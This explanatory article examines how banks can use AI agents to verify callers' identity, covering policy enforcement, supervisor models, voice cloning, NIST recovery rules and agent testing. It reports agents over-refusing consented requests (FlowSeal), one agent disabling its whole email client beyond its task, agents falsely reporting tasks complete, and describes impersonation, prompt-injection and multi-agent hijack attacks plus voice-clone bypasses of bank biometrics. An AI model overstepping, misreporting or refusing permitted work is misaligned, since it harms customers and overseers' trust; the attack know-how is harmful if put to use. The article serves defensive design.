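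FlowSeal was also overcautious. When the person concerned was willing to consent, the agent delivered the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for defences based on instructions alone. It often failed to ask for consent. On tasks that needed no private data, it completed 72.4%, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

Not every test shows a clear need for such software. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that all the models it evaluated resisted 105 prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test set, without any enforcement. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defence, and Shim and colleagues' attacks contained no injected commands for a model to recognise. Shim and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, so their results don't show how well FlowSeal would resist it.

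The basic rule is easier to apply for a bank than for a personal agent. Before authentication, the caller is an unknown recipient, and the model doesn't need to read any customer's record. After the caller passes, the software can restrict Dana's data to the current call and the addresses already on her account. This would stop the email to a mistyped address.

The bank still has to write the rules correctly. *SPA* (2026) points out that when each tool has its own detailed policy, security depends on every policy being correct and complete. Instagram's attackers needed only one missing comparison. Information-flow control also doesn't verify who is calling. If an impostor passes the identity check by saying "Biscuit", the software will label the impostor as Dana and release Dana's data.

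### Can a second model check the first?

A company might instead add a second language model to supervise the agent. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) includes instructions for such a supervisor to approve searches for a customer's account but reject any change to the account until the agent has confirmed the customer's identity.

The rule is the same one the bank's server enforces with a token. But the server checks for a token that only the verification software can create, whereas the supervisor reads an account of what happened and judges whether it amounts to confirmation. A caller who can mislead the agent might also mislead the supervisor with the same story, particularly if both run on the same model.

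Models can be quite accurate at this kind of reading. *VAmoS Part Deux* compared a model's judgements with those of ordinary code on 744 checks of recorded test calls. When they disagreed, the model was right seven times and the code eight times. The code's mistakes all came from interpreting speech, such as an amount the agent said in an unexpected way. Code wouldn't have that problem when comparing a token with an account number, because no speech is involved. The model sometimes overlooked evidence or gave inconsistent verdicts, and if a model supervising the agent is inconsistent, an attacker has a reason to call again.

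Splitting the identity check among several agents doesn't remove the problem. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacked a simulated financial service in which several agents shared the work of checking identity, devices and policy. When the attacker could manipulate two of the agents, 60.0% to 88.3% of attempts to hijack account access succeeded, depending on the model. An ordinary caller wouldn't start with that much control. The agents that carried out requests relied on other agents' reports that the customer was genuine, and a compromised agent can fake such a report, though it can't produce a signature from Dana's passkey.

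## What can be done for people who have lost their phone or password?

Dana Whitlock leaves her phone on a train and calls her bank from a friend's. Her passkey and banking app were on the lost phone, and any texted code or call-back will reach whoever finds it. An impostor will tell the same story to explain why they lack the usual proof. The agent has to tell the two callers apart when neither can offer much more than a remembered answer such as "Biscuit".

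Losing only a password is less serious. If Dana can still log in another way, such as through the app, NIST treats choosing a new password as adding a login method, not as account recovery. For this reason, NIST advises services to encourage customers to keep at least two separate login methods.

### Who gets turned away?

Most people manage to get back in. *We've Disabled MFA for You* cites smartphone research that found existing fallback methods largely sufficient, but a minority of people struggled because they didn't know what to do or had no other method.

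Older customers can fail identity checks even when they haven't lost anything. *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), from New Zealand's bank complaints service, the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes an older woman, whom it calls Georgia, who phoned her bank in August 2025 about her statements. The bank's procedure allowed one miss in four questions. Georgia missed two of the first three, including when she had opened a particular account, a question the ombudsman thought few long-standing customers could answer. Staff could not change the questions or use their own judgement. Georgia said the call made her feel like a scammer. The ombudsman didn't uphold her complaint but suggested that the bank review its questions.

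A month earlier, the same service had rejected a complaint that requiring an app for two-factor authentication discriminated against older people. According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025), the bank had met its duty to them because it offered alternatives by phone and at a branch. So people without smartphones depend on how good those alternatives are, and Georgia's call shows how poor a phone check can be.

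Some people have no private place to receive a code. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web authentication, notes that a text message may be better for someone who has only a shared email account.

When a daughter caring for her father reads out his PIN to pay his gas bill, the agent cannot distinguish her from a thief who has found it. Accepting her would mean authenticating the wrong person, but refusing her would leave the bill unpaid. The bank can avoid this by registering her as his representative, with her own login and limited powers.

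Someone fleeing an abusive partner faces an attacker who knows the answers to their security questions. In the 1991 experiment, romantic partners guessed 38% of answers with one try at each, even without an abuser's motive to control the other person's money.

### What happens to 100,000 callers?

Suppose 100,000 people call a bank to recover their accounts, and 100 of them are impostors. This share is plausible, since ABA Banking Journal (2026), a trade magazine, reports that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent, or about 133 in 100,000.

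The bank asks each caller two questions. Using Google's estimate that 59% of honest users remember both answers:

honest callers turned away = 99,900 × 0.41 ≈ 41,000

If the impostors can only guess, about one of the 100 gets in. If they have breached records that contain the answers, nearly all of them do. Almost 100 of the roughly 59,000 successful callers would then be impostors, or about one in 600. Only one in 1,000 of the original callers was an impostor, so a caller who passed the check would be slightly more likely to be an impostor than before.

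The bank also has to deal with the 41,000. If staff spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take about 10,250 hours, or roughly six people working full time for a year. A large bank could afford this, but the staff would need better evidence of identity than answers to the two questions, because the impostors who failed them would be in the same queue.

### How software recognises a voice

Voice recognition is attractive for recovery because Dana can't leave her voice on a train. When she enrols, a neural network turns a recording of her speech into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint. When someone later calls as Dana, the network makes a second list, and the software measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

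similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The software accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine customers. Researchers often report the *equal error rate*, which *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) defines as the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common.

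Recognizing a speaker is much harder on phone calls than in clean recordings. *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24* (Barahona, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on NIST's 2024 evaluation, which mixed phone calls with sound from video, in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. One network design had an equal error rate of 0.76% on clips from web video but 8.06% on NIST's test. The best single system reached 6.47%. In *Beyond EER* (2026), most error rates were below 7%, but two of the four matchers reached 22.1% and 29.7% on one set of recordings sampled at 8 kHz, which is typical of phone lines.

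At an error rate of 6.47%, a bank would turn away about 6,500 of the 99,900 honest callers instead of 41,000, and let in six or seven of the 100 impostors. This is much better than security questions, provided the impostors use their own voices.

### What happens when the voice is a clone?

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set their voice matcher to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors. It accepted clones from the three programs 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time. Genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 for similarity, and the clones averaged between 0.56 and 0.68.

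Hong and colleagues describe their target as commercial systems, but they trained the matcher themselves, so a bank's product might do better or worse. Few customers have 20 minutes of clear speech online, though some cloning programs need only a minute or two.

Banks can add a second program that checks for signs of synthetic speech. The one Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from programs it was trained on, but 24.84% when they added fakes from eight other systems. At the threshold that gives the higher rate, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of genuine callers. Criminals can use a newer program than those the detector was trained on.

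Journalists have fooled banks' voice recognition systems. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the BBC reporter Vahl describes playing a clone of her own voice, made from a radio interview, to Santander and Halifax. Both accepted it, even when she played it through an iPad speaker. She called from her registered number, so a thief would also have needed her phone. But a bank can't require the registered number when it uses voice to restore access for customers who have lost their phones. HSBC's system had accepted a customer's non-identical twin years before voice cloning became easy, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*.

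Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud through voice recognition, and both banks said it was safer than knowledge questions. It may well be safer against someone who has a stolen file but no recording of the customer's voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) notes that banks rarely publish their internal audits, so outsiders can't check such claims. It also notes that background noise and illness cause false rejections, after which banks usually fall back on PINs or security questions. An impostor could fail the voice check on purpose, claim to have a cold, and be given the fallback instead.

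Regulators have moved further than banks against voice authentication. NIST has banned voice comparison, and Kamel and colleagues report that European regulators have questioned whether voice alone meets the legal standard for authenticating payments. *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, an opinion article by Jakimenko (2026), argues that the European Union's AI Act should include rules on identity verification but doesn't. Halifax was still using voice recognition in November 2025. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*, a British customer complained that Halifax had refused to enrol him and wouldn't say why. The ombudsman sided with the bank and observed that voice recognition isn't suitable or effective for everyone.

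### Can a face replace the lost phone?

American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes how some banks ask customers for a selfie to match against their identity document, or for a short video to show that a live person is on camera. Dana can't use face matching on her phone once it is gone, so the bank would have to compare her face with a picture it already holds.

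NIST sets minimum standards for face matching at login. For every demographic group, the system must accept no more than one in 10,000 other people who aren't trying to imitate the customer, and it should reject fewer than 5% of genuine customers. It must also try to detect fakes, and in testing should accept fewer than 7% of them. If a bank's system only just met these targets, it would turn away about 5,000 of the 99,900 honest callers and could let in up to seven of 100 impostors on their first attempt.

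Those tests use fakes shown to a camera, such as a photo or a mask. An attacker can instead bypass the camera and feed generated video into the software. NIST advises services to check that the images come from a genuine, known sensor, but Dana is borrowing a friend's phone, which the bank has never seen.

The charity Age UK warns in *AI scams* that fakes can now turn their heads or wave a hand on a video call, so asking a caller to move no longer proves that they are real. It also warns that criminals can use photos and voice clips from social media to get past photo checks and voice-recognition banking. This is advice to the public and doesn't cover how often such attacks work.

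### Why keep these signals at all?

A voice match is good evidence against an impostor unless the impostor has cloned the customer's voice, and the bank can't tell whether that has happened. The matcher in Hong and colleagues' test accepted clones 43.1% to 82.7% of the time. Even if it had accepted every genuine customer, a match would have been only 1.2 to 2.3 times as likely from the real person as from a clone, which is poor evidence.

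The bank can still use a voice match to support other evidence, such as a code that Dana saved at home. An attacker would then need both the code and a clone of her voice. A poor match could prompt further checks, but it shouldn't lock her out, because she may have a cold or be calling from a noisy station. The bank also shouldn't accept a match in place of stronger evidence, because she can't change her voice once someone has copied it, as Kamel and colleagues note.

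### What NIST requires for recovery

NIST recognises four ways to recover an account, and none of them uses security questions. A service must support at least one of the four. It may also offer its own method, such as talking to an agent, if it analyses and documents the risks.

- **A saved code** is a long random code that Dana prints or writes down in advance. It must contain at least 64 random bits, which makes guessing hopeless. The service stores only a hash of it and replaces the code after use.
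- **An issued code** goes to an address already on file. It needs at least six digits and expires after 10 minutes by text or voice call, 24 hours by email, or 21 days by post within the contiguous United States.
- **A recovery contact** is someone Dana has chosen to receive a code for her. The code can last an extra 24 hours so that the contact has time to pass it on.
- **Repeated identity proofing** means going through the enrolment checks again. If the service kept a good copy of her documents or a biometric sample, it may repeat only the step that links her to them.

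One code is enough for a basic account that never required proof of identity. For an account that supports two-factor authentication, Dana must provide two codes obtained in different ways, provide one code and use a remaining login method such as her password, or repeat identity proofing. A texted code and an emailed one wouldn't count as obtained in different ways, because both are issued codes. If she still knows her password, a code sent to her sister would be enough.

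Accounts with the strictest identity checks require a biometric comparison with a sample taken in person at enrolment.

The service must also notify the customer of every recovery, at all the electronic addresses on file, and explain what to do if they didn't request it. If the only electronic address is the one that received the recovery code, the service must send a letter as well, since a thief who controls that address could delete the warning.

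A private bank could follow these rules voluntarily to avoid letting a conversation alone decide who gets an account.

### Who does each route leave out?

| Route | Who can't use it | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Code saved in advance | People who never saved it or left it behind | Find the printed copy, or trick the owner into reading it out |
| Code sent to an address on file | People who have moved or lost their only number | Take over the number or mailbox, or intercept the letter |
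| Trusted contact | People with nobody they trust | Deceive the contact, or be the contact |
| Waiting period with notice | People who need money today | Strike while the owner is away, or control the address that gets the notice |
| Visit in person | People who are housebound, abroad or far from a branch | Bring forged documents or bribe a clerk |
| Document check from a distance | People without current documents or a camera | Send an altered scan or generated video |
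| Transfer to a trained human | People who find phone calls hard to follow | Persuade or bribe the employee |

Saved codes resist attack well, but users who lose them can be locked out. IDPro, an association for identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes loses the account for good. That may be acceptable for a discussion site, but a bank can't permanently deny Dana access to her savings because she lost her codes.

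A voice clone can fool a trusted contact. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a study in which listeners recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. Dana's sister should therefore pass on the code in person, or ask Dana something that only the two of them would know and no company stores.

A waiting period is useful because it doesn't require the bank to judge the caller. The bank announces the request to every address on file, waits perhaps three days, and restores access if nobody objects. If 90 of the 100 targeted customers saw the notice and objected, ten impostors would succeed, and the honest callers would all get in eventually. NIST warns that recovery may involve long waits but doesn't set a waiting period. Whoever found Dana's phone might also see the notice and cancel her request, so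 an objection should send the case to a person instead of ending it.

Dana doesn't have to wait to report the phone lost. NIST says one authentication factor should be enough for such a report, and that failing to cancel a compromised login method usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. So the bank's agent could block the phone's access immediately, on weaker evidence than it would need to let her in. A malicious caller could use this to inconvenience her, but not to take her money.

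Fraud can still happen when people prove their identity at a branch, but IDPro points out that it is much harder to commit on a large scale. A fraudster has to take forged papers to each branch in person, which limits the number of attempts. Remote document checks lose this advantage, and more than half of the Belgian organisations that asked for an identity card accepted an altered scan.

A trained human can notice that Georgia is confused by a bad question and ask for different evidence. But Clorox alleges that its help desk gave a hacker a password without any check, and AI-generated video makes such deception easier. Fortune reports that in January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Criminals also used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, according to *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging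 fraud* (McConvey, October 2026). Staff should be allowed to choose which evidence to ask for, but not to restore access without any. For large accounts, the software could also require a second employee's approval.

### When the attacker lives in the house

If Dana were leaving an abusive husband, several of these routes could fail at once. He may know where she keeps her saved code, read their shared mailbox, open letters from the bank and be her trusted contact. A recovery notice could warn him that she is leaving, and he could pose as her to object to the request.

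Two pieces of evidence are worth little more than one if the same person can get both. The bank could let her prove her identity at a branch, then replace every address, contact and code in one visit and end all existing sessions. It would also need to send the usual notice somewhere her husband can't read it. If her documents are still in the house, she may need an employee who can accept other proof, but he could send someone to that employee with a similar story.

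## How should an AI agent behave while checking a caller's identity?

Software can withhold Dana Whitlock's records from a caller who hasn't passed the identity check, but the agent still has to talk to that caller. One careless sentence can reveal to an impostor where Dana banks or which of two answers was right. Being cold and suspicious also does harm, because most people who fail the check are honest.

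### Before the check

A caller who says "It's Dana" has told the agent only which account to ask about. The agent should treat the caller as unknown until the verification software reports a pass, even if the caller knows the bank's procedures well. Shapira and colleagues write that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority." One of their agents obeyed a researcher who had merely copied its owner's name. The drawback is that Dana has to answer the questions again if the line drops.

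Until the caller passes the identity check, the agent should say nothing about the account, including whether it exists. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends giving the same reply whether the account doesn't exist, the account is locked, or the password is wrong. After a password reset request, the user is told that the service will send an email if the address is in its database.

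OWASP acknowledges that such replies can confuse honest users and drive some of them away. Dana might mistype her address and wait for an email that never comes. The agent can reduce this problem by reading back what the caller just said and asking, "You gave me a number ending in 32, is that right?" This reveals nothing as long as the agent does it for both right and wrong numbers.

The agent also shouldn't open a customer's record until the caller passes the check. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes the reasoning of an agent that was checking a customer's email and billing address. The agent had the whole record, so it could also see that the customer was on a watchlist, had a "critical" risk level and had worried staff with past refunds. Its reasoning included a reminder not to share any of this. If separate software had compared the email and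 billing address with the record, the agent would have had none of this information at that stage. Dana would notice only a short pause after the check, while the agent fetches what she asked for.

### While the caller answers

The caller should supply every fact. "What is your date of birth?" is safe, but "Is it still 14 March?" gives the answer away.

Some contact centres follow only half of this rule. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examines software that marks recorded calls. The software's marking scheme forbids agents to be the first to state a customer's birth date, address or insurance number, but lets them confirm a detail once the caller has provided it. An agent could therefore get full marks while confirming an impostor's correct guesses before the identity check is complete.

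An agent shouldn't give hints while checking a caller's identity. NIST doesn't let customers store a password hint that someone who hasn't logged in can see. That rule covers only stored hints, but a hint the agent makes up on the spot helps an impostor just as much. Without hints, some honest callers who only needed a nudge will fail the check.

OWASP says it can help to ask for a few randomly chosen characters of a memorable word, while NIST requires services to ask for the whole password. On a phone call, asking for the second and fifth letters keeps the complete word out of the recording. But two letters have at most 676 combinations, and a bank can't check single letters against a hash of the whole word. Recordings of several calls may also reveal the full word when combined.

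After the caller answers, the agent should say only whether the whole check passed, because saying which detail was wrong lets an attacker guess each one separately. NIST advises services to tell a user when a login failed because the login method had expired, whereas OWASP recommends the same message for every failure. A bank can satisfy both by telling the caller only that the check failed and sending the explanation to the account holder at an address already on file. The drawback is that account holders have to check their messages to find out what went wrong.

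A caller's claim of authority, urgency, prior approval or an earlier conversation should not replace the check. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well language models resist AI-generated scams, includes two relevant cases. In one, the contact is a real member of staff, but official records assign the matter to another team. In the other, the contact is the right person but says an application has final approval when it has only passed a preliminary review. So confirming that someone works for the bank doesn't prove that they may act on Dana's account or that anyone approved the action. The agent should look for an approval in the bank's own records.

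Zhang and Yang found that extra reasoning rarely helped against impersonation, because the model typically began by asserting that it had consent and reasoned from there. A firm rule burdens people in real emergencies, who have to complete the same check as everyone else. The bank can partly ease that burden by keeping the check short and having a person available at all hours.

An agent may also improvise when a tool is missing or fails. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly confirming that the confidential information was gone. A bank's agent might invent its own questions when the verification tool stops responding. It should instead say that it can't complete the check right now, and the software shouldn't count the attempt as a failure. An outage would then shut out every honest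 caller, so the bank needs trained staff to take over.

### After a pass

If Dana asks for her balance, the agent should tell her only the balance, not her recent payments or address. The caller may still be an impostor even after answering the security questions correctly, since more than half of the suspicious attempts on the IRS site passed its questions. Giving only the balance barely inconveniences Dana, because she can ask for more.

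An agent should ask for stronger proof before changing contact details or moving money. OWASP recommends asking for the current credentials again before a customer changes a password or email address, or sends a purchase to a new address. It also recommends a new check after an account recovery. When a customer adds a login method, NIST requires proof at the strongest level the account supports or the strongest level at which the new method will be used, whichever is lower. This stops someone who got in with a texted code from registering a passkey, which is a stronger login method.

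OWASP and NIST disagree about what counts as stronger proof. OWASP lists a challenge question as one way to repeat the check, while NIST doesn't accept such questions as authentication. NIST's position makes more sense for a bank, because an impostor who passed the first check by saying "Biscuit" may well know the next answer too.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which models fraud that uses generative AI, proposes that large payments require approval from two people who each verify the request separately. This suits a company's finance department better than Dana, who has nobody to countersign for her. Even a second check on her phone will delay her, and if she has no strong login method she may have to visit a branch.

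The bank should then notify Dana through contact details it had before the call. If an impostor has just replaced her email address, a notice sent only to the new one would not reach her. NIST requires services to support at least two addresses for such notices. Customers who get many notices may stop reading them, so the bank should send them only for important changes.

### After a failure

An honest caller who fails authentication needs another way to get help. Li and colleagues instructed the model in their simulated bank to "NEVER refuse to help or redirect customers to other channels", and to ask for the correct information and try again if authentication fails. An agent that follows these instructions can only offer a forgetful customer another attempt.

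The agent should instead name a recovery route that works, such as a code sent to details on file or a transfer to trained staff. NIST requires services to offer a way to resolve complaints and problems with authentication, to make it easy to find and use, and to assess whether it works. Its volume on enrolment also recommends training staff to recognise signs of coercion or distress, which matters if someone next to Dana is telling her what to say.

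The agent shouldn't accuse the caller, even when it has reason to be suspicious. An accusation humiliates an honest person, and an impostor learns from it which behaviour to change. The agent can record its suspicion where other agents and staff will see it, and keep giving the caller the same polite reply.

A transfer to a human also needs safeguards. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers to a person and 4.1% of calm ones, although none of the tasks required a transfer. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the whole gap. Still, an impostor who shouts may reach a person sooner. That person should see on screen that the caller has already failed the identity check.

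### One distressed caller, two agents

Suppose a woman calls the bank in tears. She says that she is Dana Whitlock, that her father is in hospital, and that she needs to know whether Friday's payment to his care home went through. She may be Dana, or someone who knows Dana's phone number and that her father is ill.

A kind but careless agent says, "I'm so sorry, Dana. I have your account here. What was your first pet called?" The caller now knows that Dana banks there, which is the first leak. She guesses "Buddy" and says she can't think straight. "Don't worry, the phone number is right," the agent tells her, "and the name is something you might have with a cup of tea." This second leak confirms the number and nearly gives away the answer. When she asks for another way to prove her identity, the agent offers to post a code to 41 Elm Street, which is the third leak because another company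 may accept the address as proof of identity. The caller hasn't passed the check, but she can hang up, work out that the answer is "Biscuit" and call back.

A better agent starts with, "I'm sorry, that sounds very hard. I can't discuss any account until I've finished a short check." This agent is just as sympathetic, but it doesn't suggest that the caller is Dana or that Dana has an account. It then asks for the phone number and the security answer. When the caller guesses "Buddy", the agent says, "I couldn't complete the check with those details." It would say the same whichever detail was wrong.

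The caller begs to know which one it was and says a colleague checked her identity an hour ago. "I can't tell you that," the agent replies, "and I can't accept an earlier check in place of this one. Those rules are the same for everyone." The last sentence makes clear that the refusal isn't an accusation.

Then it tells her what she can do next: "I can put you through to a person who can look at other evidence. Or, if the bank has contact details for you, it can send a recovery code there. The care home can also tell you whether the money has arrived." By saying "if," the agent avoids confirming that there is an account. The care home may be able to answer her question without the bank disclosing anything.

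The better agent would still be slower for the real Dana. The careless one might have helped her remember the name and told her about the payment within a minute, but now she has to wait for a person or a code.

### When the bank calls Dana

Dana also needs to know who she is talking to. *BVI* (2026), which proposes a way to verify claims of identity, opens with a call from a woman who says she is from the bank's fraud team and needs to confirm a few details. The person who answers can judge the caller only by how she sounds and how well she knows the script, and both are now easy to fake.

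Phone networks offer limited help in checking who is calling. Some digitally sign calls, but the signature confirms a phone number and its assignment, not the organisation the caller claims to represent. According to *BVI*, text messages in Australia come with a statement about the sender backed by an official register, but nothing equivalent exists for voice calls.

If the bank's agent phones Dana and asks her to read out a code, she learns that real banks do this and becomes more likely to give a code to an impostor who calls and asks for one. An agent that makes outgoing calls should therefore never ask for a code, a password or a security answer. It can tell Dana that the bank would like to speak to her, ask her to call the number on her card or open the app, and hang up.

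The agent shouldn't give the caller a phone number to call. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* advises verifying a request through a contact method stored beforehand, never through a number or link supplied during the conversation. It adds that the FBI gave similar advice in 2025 about voice messages that may be AI-generated.

This way of calling takes longer, and some customers won't ring back. If the call concerns a suspicious payment, the bank can hold it until Dana responds. The bank also has to accept a small disclosure, because whoever picks up her phone learns that the bank wants to speak to her.

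A bank could use cryptography to prove to a customer that its call is real. With *CallShield* (2026), the bank and the customer share a secret key in advance, for example when she registers. The system adds a watermark to the call's audio, and her device checks the watermark with that key. This would stop an impostor who had only faked the bank's phone number, but both sides need the system. More simply, the bank could show a message in its app saying that it is calling now, which an impostor couldn't produce without access to the bank's systems.

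The bank's messages should also match what its agent does on incoming calls. If the bank texts Dana never to share a code with anyone and the agent then asks her to read it aloud, she has to ignore either the text or the agent. Having her type the code on the keypad or in the app avoids the conflict.

### Can the agent refuse without lying?

An agent can keep a secret without saying anything false. If Dana is a customer, "I can't find an account in that name" is a lie. The agent can instead say "I can't discuss any account until I've completed the check", which is true whether or not she is a customer. The agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* planned an honest reply that would tell the customer the case needed a specialist review but leave out the risk flags.

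Not all of OWASP's recommended replies meet this standard. It suggests "Invalid user ID or password" for every failed login, which is false when the password was right but the account is locked. "I couldn't complete the check" reveals no more and is true in every case. However, the agent has to use the same words every time, because saying "I can't discuss that" only when there is something to hide gives the secret away.

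A bank could go further and give suspected impostors decoy answers, such as a false address or balance. This could waste a criminal's time, and the false address might help to trace the criminal if it turned up elsewhere. But the agent would have to identify impostors reliably, and if it could do that, it wouldn't need decoys. If the real Dana failed the check, she might hear a false balance and miss her rent. Decoys may not fool determined attackers for long either, as the SaTML competition showed.

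Lying to callers would also make it harder for the bank to rely on what the agent says. Shapira and colleagues found that several agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't, though nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. If the bank tells its agent to lie to some callers, such errors become harder to spot, because staff reading a transcript can't tell an intended lie from a mistake.

A false pet name that the bank plants only as an alarm avoids most of these problems, because the agent never has to say anything untrue.

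### Which rules should software enforce?

Putting all these rules in the agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's warning, from its separate guidance on language models, against relying on a system prompt "as a security control". They add that a language model shouldn't be the only judge of a decision with serious consequences.

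Software has to enforce a rule if an impostor could take Dana's money or data when the model broke it just once. The bank can rely on the model to follow a rule if breaking it would only make the conversation awkward.

| Rule | The model's part | The software's part |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records closed before a pass | Ask for the details | Refuse every request that lacks a valid session token |
| Give one overall result | Deliver it kindly | Return only pass or fail |
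| Accept no story in place of the check | Explain the refusal | Look for approvals in the bank's own records |
| Limit failed attempts | Say what the caller can do next | Count failures per account, across all channels |
| Require stronger proof for risky changes | Explain the extra step | Block the change until the proof arrives |
| Notify the account holder | Mention that a notice will go out | Send it to addresses already on file |
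| Offer recovery | Listen, and suggest a suitable route | Send codes only to details on file |

*VAmoS Part Deux* tested fourteen voice systems. In 99.0% of the 3,635 graded calls, the agent neither used an account tool nor disclosed anything before the caller had passed the identity check. It broke this rule in the other 36 or so calls. The result has two limitations: a call in which the caller never passed could also count as a success, and the callers were playing honest customers who weren't trying to break the rules. The same agents were much worse at doing what the customer wanted, making the right changes to the account in only 54.8% of calls.

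Some rules are hard to enforce with software. For example, the model can invent a reason for a failure even when the verification tool returns only "fail". One remedy is for the software to supply the exact sentence the caller hears after a failure. One version of Zhang and Yang's defence similarly gave the agent a single permitted reply while it waited for consent. An upset caller will find such a sentence robotic, so the bank should script only the statement of the result and let the model choose the words around it.

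More detailed instructions can make a model less safe. While Zhang and Yang were developing their final defence, one rewrite with a longer procedure for checking identity raised average leak velocity, their score for how soon data leaks, from 17% to 51%. A bank that edits its prompt after an incident could make its agent less safe without noticing, unless it tests the new version.

Official guidance on how an agent should conduct these conversations is still developing. OWASP's examples of good and bad replies are messages from login pages. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds, which supports giving the important duties to software rather than the model. Shapira and colleagues report that NIST announced an AI agent standards initiative in February 2026, with identity, authorisation and security among its priorities.

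### Testing the agent

A bank can use test callers to check how its agent behaves before any customers speak to it. The test accounts should belong to invented people, and every detail should be unique so that software can search the transcripts for it. If the bank puts one pet name in the customer record, another in the notes from earlier calls and a third in the agent's instructions, it can tell which source a leaked name came from. People should also read a sample of the transcripts, because a search for the pet name "Biscuit" won't find a hint that the name is something people eat with tea.

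The callers should include honest people as well as impostors.

| Test caller | What the caller has | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared customer | Every answer and her own phone | Gets what she asked for and nothing more |
| Forgetful customer | One wrong answer | Gets no hint, and reaches a working recovery route |
| Customer in a noisy room | Every answer, with a television on | Passes, perhaps after repeating herself |
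| Stranger | A name and a phone number | Learns nothing, including whether there is an account |
| Supposed insider | Staff names and knowledge of procedures | Has to complete the normal check |
| Relative | The pet's name, and sometimes the phone | Can't change contact details without stronger proof |
| Criminal with a stolen file | Every answer but not the phone | Fails, if the check requires more than answers |

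The plan should include a noisy room because background speech badly confuses voice agents. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents completed 38.7% of calls in quiet conditions but only 8.6% with a television on, and some of them treated the broadcast as the caller's words. Names cause trouble too. The study's verification tool accepted names that sounded alike, and requiring an exact match would have rejected 1,027 of the 4,200 calls, about a quarter, at that step. Even with this leniency, the tool could reject a caller named Camila if the agent heard her name as "Kamila".

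Some test impostors should try repeatedly and switch channels. One might fail twice in the chat, call the phone line, and then email to claim that the phone agent had already approved the request. The testers should check that the system counts failures across all channels together and that the second agent can see why the first was suspicious. They should also plant a false note saying that the customer has already proved her identity, and check whether the next agent accepts it.

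The bank needs to measure three rates separately:

false acceptance = impostor attempts that gained access ÷ all impostor attempts

false rejection = honest callers who never gained access ÷ all honest callers

disclosure = calls without a pass that revealed account information ÷ all calls without a pass

An agent that rejected every caller would score zero for false acceptance and disclosure, and only its 100% false rejection rate would show that it was useless. Zhang and Yang faced this problem in their main simulations, where the person concerned could never give consent. Refusing was always correct, so they had to evaluate helpfulness separately. The bank should also report the share of *attackers* who eventually succeed, because an attacker who fails on the first nineteen calls may get in on the twentieth.

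Each test needs many repetitions. In Zhang and Yang's search, one attack happened to run twice with identical wording, and its leak velocity was 92% the first time and 50% the second. Even if 300 impostor attempts in a row failed, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

Testers should judge calls by what happened in the bank's systems, since neither the caller's nor the agent's account is reliable. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the simulated callers declared 2,072 calls successful, but 54.2% of these failed the benchmark's checks, often because the agent had promised a change it hadn't made correctly. The researchers also excluded 305 calls in which the simulated caller departed from the script, for example by skipping a request or hanging up early. They excluded passes as well as failures, so that calls made easier by a caller's mistake wouldn't inflate an agent's score.

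Software can make the thousands of calls needed for good statistics, but people should make some of them, because Li and colleagues found that human attackers got past the identity check more often than GPT-4o did.

Sending the same testers to the bank's human staff would show whether the agent is an improvement. *Domijn* (2026) describes a small test of human staff. Researchers phoned the customer service of companies that register internet domain names and tried to get into an account. One company could do nothing without a customer number, and the researchers never gained access on any call. But they mainly wanted to learn what information the staff would ask for and weren't trying to be as persuasive as possible, so a determined fraudster might have done better.
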